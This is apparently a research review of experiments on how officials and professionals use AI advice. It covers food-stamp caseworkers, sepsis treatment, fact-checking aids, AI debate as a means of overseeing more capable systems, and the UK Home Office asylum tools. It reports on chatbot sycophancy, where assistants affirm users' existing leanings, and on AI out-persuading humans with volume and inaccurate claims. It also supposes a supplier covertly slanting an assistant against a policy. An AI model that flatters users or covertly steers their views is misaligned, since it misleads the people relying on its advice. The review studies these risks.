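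Two further problems could distort the averages. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which may mean that some with weaker results were not published, although a standard test for missing studies found none. The AI agents may also have misread papers. A checking agent from another company's model family agreed with 83% of the decisions to include or exclude a paper, in a sample of 30, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30.

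### Caseworkers and the food stamp rules

Gosciak and colleagues note that little of this research concerns public services. Between May and July 2025, they tested 125 caseworkers, who had four years' experience on average. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules. These came from a bank of 770 questions, and specialists in auditing food stamp cases had verified the answers. The questions were deliberately hard, with topics that reflected real mistakes by government agencies.

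A control group of 31 caseworkers answered the questions without help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had collected right and wrong suggestions from LLMs beforehand. By choosing which to show, they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% (21 wrong suggestions) to 100%.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Their average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
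| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the poor chatbots improved caseworkers' accuracy, but going from good chatbots to nearly perfect ones added only three percentage points. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers' accuracy started to lag behind the chatbot's when the chatbot was right around 80% of the time, and fell far behind when it was right more than 90% of the time. Even with a chatbot that was never wrong, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right, compared with 22% for those without one. The plateau starts close to the accuracy of a real chatbot that the company Nava built for these caseworkers, which got 85% of the study's questions right.

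The caseworkers could not tell how accurate their chatbot was. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between its perceived and true accuracy. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their agreement did not change significantly with its quality. "Underreliance" is a judgment made with hindsight, because someone who does not know whether a chatbot is right 53% or 100% of the time has some reason to hold back. Gosciak and colleagues suggest giving users an estimate of the chatbot's accuracy.

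Whether a chatbot helps also depends on how much the user already knows. For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both a correct suggestion and a plausible wrong one, so they could compare their effects. The last column below, calculated from the other three, shows how accurate a chatbot must be on such questions before its right suggestions make up for the harm from its wrong ones.

| Question | Accuracy with no suggestion | With a correct one | With a wrong one | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
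|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Almost any chatbot helps on hard questions, because people rarely know the answer already, so wrong suggestions do little harm. On easy questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds, according to Gosciak and colleagues, so a chatbot that is right 80% of the time does slightly more harm than good. The figures for easy questions are rough, since only four of the 35 questions were easy. Experts also chose the most plausible wrong suggestions, and less plausible ones might mislead fewer people.

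Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility. But judging by the table, a ban would remove help where caseworkers need it most if the consequential questions are also the hard ones.

The experiment probably overstates the usefulness of chatbots in one respect, because caseworkers did not have to write prompts. When the researchers put 89 of the questions to Nava's chatbot without the multiple-choice options, its accuracy fell from 85% to 76%. Even with ready-made suggestions, caseworkers saved almost no time. The median question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

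### When people keep their first answer

People disregard good advice in other fields too. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. Most of the experiments, and so their AI systems, predate 2025.

In 100 typical cases, the AI contradicted a person's wrong judgment about 21 times and a right one about 13 times. In these disagreements, people who were wrong accepted the correction only 34% of the time, and people who were right kept their answer 80% of the time. The advice therefore corrected about seven decisions and turned about three wrong, a net gain of four or five. If people had always followed the AI, the net gain would have been about eight.

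Berger and colleagues propose asking the person and the AI separately. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by combining answers that people had already given without AI. The tiebreak was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. On the rounded figures above, it gains roughly as much as following the AI every time, but a person still agrees with every final decision.

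The method has two drawbacks. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, whose time an office might use better elsewhere. The second person rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers, while people who saw the advice and disagreed with it rejected 80%. An office that fears the AI's mistakes more than its own staff's, for example because the AI tends to refuse valid asylum claims, might prefer the less accurate method.

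### A tool that adjudicators liked

Officials have to find out what happened in a case as well as decide it. In Colorado's unemployment insurance programme, the adjudicator who decides a claim may need to question both the claimant and the former employer about why a job ended. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a tool with the state's labour department to help with this questioning, and tested it there. The tool suggests topics to pursue, such as an accusation that the claimant fell asleep on a night shift, and drafts questions for the adjudicator to edit.

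Eight adjudicators wrote questionnaires for 200 past claims in which the employee had quit. They worked with the tool for one week and without it for another, in random order. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. This produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the department then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts, without knowing whether an adjudicator, the tool or both had written them.

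All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it reduced the average drafting time by four seconds (*p* = 0.8), and the reviewers showed no significant preference for drafts written with it (*p* = 0.37). The average questionnaire grew from 3.8 questions to 4.3. Adjudicators sent only 22% of the tool's drafts unchanged, and on complex claims, editing took up the time that the tool had saved in drafting.

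Reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the tool's own, so the editing was worthwhile. They also preferred drafts that adjudicators wrote alone to those the tool wrote alone. This fits the meta-analysis, where people gained little from an AI that was no better than they were. The tool ran on a small open model that the department could keep inside its own secure system, and a stronger model might have done better.

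The reviewers also compared the trial questionnaires with those the department had sent when it first handled the claims. They preferred the tool's unedited draft in 54% of these comparisons and the old questionnaire in 31%. They also preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the old ones, by 56% to 26%. An agency that had only the first comparison and eight satisfied users to go on might have judged the tool a success and bought it.

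Something other than the tool therefore raised the standard. Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations: the eight adjudicators may have been better than average, they had no backlog to clear, or they took more care because they knew they were in a trial. If the lack of a backlog is the reason, the tool could still help when claims surge and a department has to hire beginners, as Magesh and colleagues expect. The trial cannot confirm this because it involved neither a surge in claims nor beginners.

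The tool may also have narrowed the gaps between adjudicators. Two of them said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. Without the tool, reviewers strongly preferred other adjudicators' drafts to those by these two, but the preference disappeared when the adjudicators had the tool. This is very weak evidence because it comes from only two people, and the researchers identified them from answers they gave after using the tool.

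The trial had only eight adjudicators, whom the department had selected, so it could also have missed a moderate benefit. It measured the quality of the questions but not whether the final decisions on the claims were right.

### Good decisions from weak advice

People can make good decisions even when the advice they receive is weak. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a system that advises on treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The system finds similar past patients and recommends the combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs that had the lowest death rate among them. Using the records of 6,928 patients, the researchers estimated that its recommendations were better overall than the treatments doctors had chosen, but had no advantage in most types of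 complex case, where doctors most want help.

The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care physicians between four and six complex cases each. Each physician saw advice in one of three formats on every case except one, chosen at random, which had no advice. Five specialists had scored all the available treatments beforehand, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the top score.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
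|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians shown a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone, and significantly better than physicians shown options to avoid. Their lead over unaided physicians could be due to chance (*p* = 0.077), and neither of the other formats differed significantly from no advice.

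Physicians given recommendations chose the recommended treatment more often than unaided physicians did, 27% of the time against 8%, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. When it was poor, however, physicians often moved to a neighbouring treatment, for instance by keeping the recommended fluids and changing the drugs. This partial acceptance rescued many decisions, because the adjusted plans were optimal much more often than plans further from the advice.

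The formula for overriding advice on yes/no questions does not allow for such adjustments, but many official decisions do. An official who disagrees with a recommended grant of £50,000 can award £30,000 or attach a condition. Doing this well takes expertise, and most of these physicians were highly experienced. The specialists' scores are also only a proxy for patient survival, which is the outcome that matters.

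The result suggests that more prescriptive advice better protects independent thinking, the opposite of what Sivaraman and colleagues had expected. They think one clear recommendation leaves physicians more attention for the patient. Of the seven physicians who wrote that the advice had made them think harder about a case, five had seen the single recommendation. Seven is a small number from which to draw a general rule about how to design advice.

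### Advisers that agree with the user

Unlike the sepsis system, a chatbot often has information about what its user wants to do, so sycophancy could push people further in the direction they already favour. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 American adults and 30 decision problems. The problems included how much of $3 to give to a stranger and whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

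Each participant worked through ten problems. For each one, they first stated which way they were leaning, then decided either immediately or after chatting with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one that the researchers had instructed to make participants feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that an average of 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. It still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chat, their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot did not change the gap significantly. So sycophancy did have an effect, but in the ordinary chatbot the useful information outweighed it. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon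 and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people apart.

Agreement among people who consult AI is not always a sign of better judgment. On problems with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which suggests that they had learned something. Errors can't be measured this way on questions of value, where opinions may converge simply because everyone consults the same system and hears the same few arguments.

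The participants also became more certain of their choices. The more sycophantic chatbot increased certainty more than the ordinary one and reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant. An official's confidence after a chat is therefore weak evidence that the chat improved the decision. A minister may also be harder to persuade than these participants, who had only just formed their leanings and had never defended them in public.

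*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a human adviser. Participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, discuss it with another participant, or decide without advice.

| Adviser | Average donation | Share of advisers who affirmed the participant's choice |
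|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 | 87% |
| Another person | £28.30 | 47% |
| None | £30.40 | – |

Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, as well as more sycophantic. But the differences in donations were not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the chatbot's advice had no effect, because the data were just 2.4 times as likely if it had none as if it had some, and the experiment could have missed a change of a few pounds.

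The chatbot's advice also differed from its own choices. When the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In the chats, it suggested donating £36.70 on average, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. A department that tested only the model's own choices would have badly misjudged the advice its staff would receive.

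### Who gains most

An average may hide losses for some users. Otis, Clarke and colleagues reported an early example in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, from a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group of owners an AI assistant that ran on GPT-4. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the trial found no significant average effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

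The stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the stronger owners were more likely to act on advice specific to their business, while the weaker ones tended to follow generic recommendations.

Several later experiments point the other way. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss by working out from several documents what was going wrong in a business and proposing a solution. The researchers recruited people with more and less education to compare how much each group gained from AI.

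Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With a GPT-4.1 assistant, both groups improved and the gap fell to 0.14. Less educated people with the assistant did considerably better than more educated people without it. The remaining gap may reflect how people used the assistant, since the more educated group wrote more detailed prompts.

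AI can reduce the advantage of experience in the same way. In a negotiation experiment, *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), people who had negotiated before prepared better than beginners when neither group used AI, but there was no detectable difference when both did. The researchers had not specifically recruited professional negotiators, so the result may not apply to experts.

*Verified, not generated* (2026) suggests how to reconcile these findings with the Kenyan trial. AI tends to narrow gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or when its output is reliably good, and to widen them when users have to decide for themselves which advice to accept. Reliable output may be the more important of the two conditions, since the Argentine participants also had to choose what to use. On this account, a new caseworker should gain more than a veteran from a chatbot that explains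 settled rules accurately, but might gain less from one that suggests ways to reorganise an office.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that students with little prior knowledge gained more from studying with an LLM, but only if they were good at interacting with it. Beginners may also be easier to sway. In an investment experiment, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people with less expertise felt more influenced by the AI, but there was weaker evidence that they moved further towards its advice.

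Sorting officials into novices and experts may be a mistake. In the food stamp experiment, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy, while the effect of a suggestion varied greatly with the difficulty of the question. A caseworker may be an expert on income limits but a novice on deductions for the self-employed, so the same chatbot could help her with one client and mislead her about another.

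A department also needs some of its novices to become experts. Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away after the main task and asked everyone to explain the root cause of the business problem. People who had used AI did no worse than the others, and the less educated group did slightly better. Those who had relied heavily on the assistant did much better if they had also put sustained effort into the task. But the experiment took about 21 minutes, which is too short to show what happens to a trainee who consults a chatbot every day for years.

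## Experiments on whether people can tell good advice from bad

A trainee who consults a chatbot every day needs to learn when not to believe it, and laws that require officials to review AI advice are written on the assumption that officials can already do this. An official's accuracy is a poor measure of this ability, because someone who accepts every answer from a good adviser will score well without catching a single mistake. A better measure is the difference between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. For a caseworker who follows 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the difference is 50 percentage points. A caseworker who follows 60% of both scores zero, and would do as well by rejecting 40% of answers at random.

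The gap equals *c* − *f*, where *c* is the share of wrong answers that an official catches and *f* is the share of right answers that the official overrides. It measures how well the official tells right answers from wrong ones, but how much to rely on the adviser also depends on the adviser's accuracy.

### Less reliance without better judgement

An aid that makes people more cautious can leave the gap between their reliance on good and bad advice unchanged, or even shrink it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 online participants logic questions from the American law school admission test and pictures of objects to count, such as jellybeans. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers selected equal amounts of good and bad advice, and measured reliance only where the advice differed from the participant's first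 answer.

One group saw the advice with no aid. Another also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third saw the words for which the model's uncertainty was highest highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. For the counting task, the table classes people as following the advice if they moved their answers all or nearly all the way to it.

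| Task | Aid | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | None | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Logic | Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Logic | Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Logic | Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Counting | None | 47% | 32% | 15 |
| Counting | Disclaimer | 39% | 21% | 18 |
| Counting | Highlighting | 30% | 23% | 7 |
| Counting | Implied answer | 34% | 33% | 1 |

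In the counting task, highlighting reduced the use of unhelpful advice from 32% to 23%, but it reduced the use of helpful advice even more. An office that recorded only the use of unhelpful advice would have mistaken this for a success. Only the disclaimer in the logic task significantly improved the balance between the use of helpful and unhelpful advice (*p* = 0.04), and with so many comparisons, one such result could be due to chance.

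### Dutch civil servants and a teacher's low score

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert when other evidence contradicts the advice. Participants in three Dutch experiments played members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. They saw a personnel officer's written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

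The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe. In two of the experiments, the researchers also gave her either a typically Dutch surname or El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan background. This tested whether people follow a low score more readily when it matches a stereotype. The table shows how often participants followed the score and dismissed her.

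| Participants | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

None of the experiments found a general bias towards the algorithm. The two groups of citizens followed it about as often as they followed the consultants, and the civil servants followed it significantly less often.

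The results on stereotypes conflict. In March 2020, citizens of Dutch descent were more likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had a Moroccan surname, though the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.042). The difference appeared mainly among participants who thought that consultants had produced the score (12.9% against 6.2%), and was smaller among those who thought an algorithm had (11.6% against 10.6%). Chance could explain this contrast too, but the experiment is only weak evidence that stereotypes affect the use of algorithmic advice in particular. The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss her if she had a Moroccan surname.

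The civil servants took part a month after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The authority had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to select applications for scrutiny. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. Consistent with this, the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms showed no significant distrust of them. But the civil servants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, because the survey came from a panel linked to the government.

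These results seem to contradict laboratory studies in aviation and healthcare, which have repeatedly found automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that people in those fields have learned to trust reliable machines, and that officials could become more deferential with experience of good systems. The task may also matter, since the school board had the contrary evidence on the same screen, whereas a pilot or a caseworker may have to look for it.

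The Dutch experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, which is a narrower question than overreliance. There was no correct decision to measure participants' choices against. If the score was 95% accurate, the nine in ten participants who overrode it may have relied on it too little.

### Warnings

The simplest aid is a notice that the system can make mistakes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments relevant to chatbots that organisations offer in their own name, such as a hospital's medical assistant. They concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the aids studied. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues (2026), medical students who saw the standard notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice as readily as students who did not see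 the notice. Spearing and colleagues (2025) found that discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of it in general, but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it gives users no reason to doubt one more than another. The disclaimer in the logic task worked better, perhaps because it included instructions to verify the advice and adapt it to the problem. Participants saw it only a few times, though, and its effect might fade with repetition because people learn to ignore repeated alarms.

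More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. A benefits office could, for example, test its chatbot on deductions for the self-employed and warn staff if it often gets them wrong. Even the 2023 study comes from outside the settings that the review was about, because field studies of organisations' own chatbots are rare.

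### Displays of confidence

Showing an AI system's certainty as a percentage beside each answer could help people check the doubtful ones, but people respond to the number whether or not it deserves attention. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as its construction had used. Participants saw the verdict and the system's certainty, and could open two documents behind the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

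Participants used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. But the researchers had selected the claims so that right and wrong verdicts were equally likely to have high certainty. The certainty figure therefore changed people's decisions, although they could not use it to identify which verdicts were right.

An LLM's stated confidence is more useful when it is accurate. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), whose work Blanchard and colleagues summarise, found that users became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones when the confidence expressed in an LLM's explanations matched the model's internal confidence. Before a department displays confidence percentages, it should therefore check how often answers marked "90%" are right, and repeat the check when the model changes.

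Users' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have judged advice correctly. In the logic task, Bo and colleagues found that people's confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had chosen well.

### Explanations and sources

Chatbots often give explanations and sources together, but the two have different effects. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated these effects in an experiment with 308 American adults. Participants answered hard yes/no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from an imaginary LLM that was wrong half the time.

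| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Three sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| An explanation and three sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

With no aid, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant.

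Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the LLM was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% if they didn't, though more careful people may have been more likely to look. The sources were also genuine and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant ones could have made wrong answers more convincing.

The option with the widest gap is not always the best for an office. Adding an explanation to the sources raised accuracy by 6.5 points when the LLM was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the LLM was wrong. On questions like these, sources with an explanation would lead to more right decisions than sources alone if the LLM was right more than about 57% of the time. Sources alone could still be preferable if following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

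Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach by putting it in the same window as the verdict. This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened a document. Participants used 73% of right verdicts and 36% of wrong ones, a gap of 38 points. Explaining the verdict or the system's uncertainty made no significant difference to how often they used right or wrong verdicts.

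The comparison with Kim and colleagues' experiment is suggestive, but it cannot show how much of the gap the evidence caused, because the tasks differed and every participant in the fact-checking study had the evidence. Choosing "more research" is also easier than finding the right answer. At the same rates, an office whose adviser was right 85% of the time would send about 322 of every 1,000 answers for more research, including 96 of the 150 wrong ones. It would accept the other 54 wrong answers.

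### Cheaper checks and the look of authority

Blanchard and colleagues explain why sources and explanations work differently by distinguishing features that make an answer easier to check from those that only make it look finished. A caseworker can check an answer against the relevant rule if she is given a link to it, but a fluent paragraph about why the answer is right may remove her wish to check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised participants' average rating of how well the LLM had justified its wrong answers from 2.8 to 5.5 out of 7. The share who said they would ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%.

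Those explanations were poor evidence because the researchers told an LLM which answer to defend, right or wrong, and asked it why that answer was correct. An LLM can usually write a persuasive paragraph for either side, so readers can learn little from the paragraph about which side is right. An accurate source is better evidence because it is harder to reconcile with a wrong answer.

Explanations can make an answer easier to check if they contain something the user can test. One wrong answer in the experiment was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Anyone who compared the figures could see that the share was only about half. Participants agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contained such contradictions, compared with 83% of those whose explanations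 were consistent.

A source that nobody opens only makes an answer look authoritative, and a statistic can do the same. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the organisations behind their documents, and some participants took numbers as a sign that a document was reliable. A department that wants staff to check answers would do better to show the relevant sentence of a regulation beside each claim than to list links at the bottom.

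### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to have officials give their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this a form of *cognitive forcing* because it makes people think about the question first. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing could reduce overreliance on a system that gave nutritional advice.

Bo and colleagues' newer experiment gives less direct evidence on the effect of deciding first, because everyone answered before seeing the advice and there was no comparison group. Answering first did not prevent overreliance. In the logic task, participants without any other aid still switched to 56% of the LLM's wrong answers. Their accuracy rose from 36% to 46%, but it would have reached 62% if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the LLM had given it.

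Deciding before seeing the advice can also make people stick to their mistakes, as they did in many of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. For an office, the main benefit of deciding first may be the record it leaves. If officials write down a provisional decision and an auditor later establishes the right one, the office can calculate how often staff changed a wrong decision to a right one after seeing the advice, and how often they did the reverse. Without that record, it cannot tell whether an official who agrees with the adviser had reached the same view independently.

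### Asking a second adviser

An official who distrusts the department's system can put the same question to a personal chatbot. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) studied how people use the two answers. In their game, 69 participants made forecasts about municipal tasks, received advice and revised their forecasts. When they received advice from both an "enterprise" AI and a personal AI, they gave weight to each and about a third of the weight to their own first forecast.

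Averaging two advisers' estimates can cancel errors in opposite directions, but it does not show which adviser is wrong. If one says that a city needs 100 shelter beds and the other says 300, an official can plan for 200 without finding out why they disagree. One system might have counted only people sleeping outdoors.

Liu and Sinchaisri also show mathematically how a second adviser could change the first adviser's advice. Suppose designers build a department's system to get officials to plan for 100 beds, and they can predict that a popular chatbot will recommend 80. Half of the officials also consult the chatbot and give the two recommendations equal weight. If officials put no weight on their own estimates, the system comes closest to its target on average by recommending 104. Officials who consult only the system then plan for 104 beds, while those who also consult the chatbot plan for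 92.

In the model, no single recommendation can do better than this, because the system has no information about who will ask for a second opinion. In the game, a cruder adjustment reduced participants' average error. But the target could just as well be a budget that the finance ministry prefers.

### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

A decision-maker can also have two advisers argue for opposite answers. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that a judge who could not find the answer alone could still tell which side had the better case, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

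Results up to 2024 depended on whether the debaters had information that the judges lacked. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger LLMs helped less capable judges when only the debaters could read the text. Kenton and colleagues found that, when debaters had no such advantage, judges who read a debate did not consistently outperform judges who answered directly. Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, where many judges already had strong beliefs. Human judges were right 70% of the time after a debate.

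In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected decisions from 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Judges first said which of two statements they believed, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. Other judges questioned a single AI "consultant" that argued for one statement, which might be the false one.

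| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both debate results were statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but the consultant's effect was not. The improvement from debate was modest. Guessing would give the right answer half the time, and the judges who read a debate had started well below that, with more room to improve. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 51% to 58%, was not significant.

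Debate was less dependable when an AI system did the judging. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. An office that replaced the human judge with a cheaper model could lose the benefit of debate. Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges deliberate. When the judges were similar, those in a minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In diverse panels, they gave up wrong answers more often.

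The method also assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models argue better for positions they already favour, and warns that a debater convinced of a wrong position could defend it just as well. If two copies of one model share a mistaken belief about benefit law, the copy arguing for the correct rule may be at a disadvantage. Debate is more promising when the debaters can quote a document that settles the question than when they have to guess what rents will be in five years.

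### Persuasive advisers

Persuasive skill is dangerous when the adviser argues for only one side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with crowd workers, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. In most of the experiments, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat. AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. AI was also more than three times as effective as canvassers at persuading people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

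Much of AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to similar lengths and speeds, AI did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across groups, persuasiveness closely followed the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not they were accurate. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

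An official with a slanted adviser should therefore not expect to recognise false claims by intuition. Asking for only the three most important claims, with a source for each, would leave few enough to check them all, although nobody has tested this with officials. Labelling the text as AI-generated is unlikely to be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labels did not make such messages less persuasive. Training may do more, as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a modest intervention gave some protection.

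The effect on opinions largely faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later. This is more reassuring about an election next year than about a contract that a minister signs the same week. The participants were online volunteers talking to a stranger, and people who would not choose such a conversation may respond differently.

Slant can also be hidden in an assistant that people use for other things. For example, a supplier could make a chatbot argue subtly against a policy whenever it came up in everyday work. The experiments did not test this, because they measured the effect of single conversations. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that because the effect fades, the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. An official may use the same assistant every day.

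A slanted adviser can also affect a decision without changing anyone's opinion, by leaving out an option or inflating an estimate. An official who has no idea what a flood barrier costs may put the inflated figure straight into the budget.

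## Observed use: what happened when officials and professionals relied on AI advice

Most experiments on AI advice end within a day, before people can form working habits around it, while records of actual use can cover months or years. Britain's asylum system has one of the fuller records, because the Home Office evaluated its two AI tools before adopting them, and campaigners, MPs and an inspector have since asked questions about them.

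### Two tools for asylum claims

One of the Home Office's two tools summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches the department's notes on applicants' countries, and decision-makers use it like a chatbot, for instance to ask how a country's authorities treat a religious minority. Both tools run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*.

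The search tool's answers are easier to check because they come with references. Decision-makers also have to open the full country note before they can use it in a decision. In the pilot, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers had left out references to keep the technology simple. A decision-maker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for the passage, and some users said they saved very little time as a result.

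The Home Office piloted the summaries in two offices between May and October 2024, and the search tool in two others from October to December.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
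| Users who replied to the survey | 26 | 39 |
| Share of them who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

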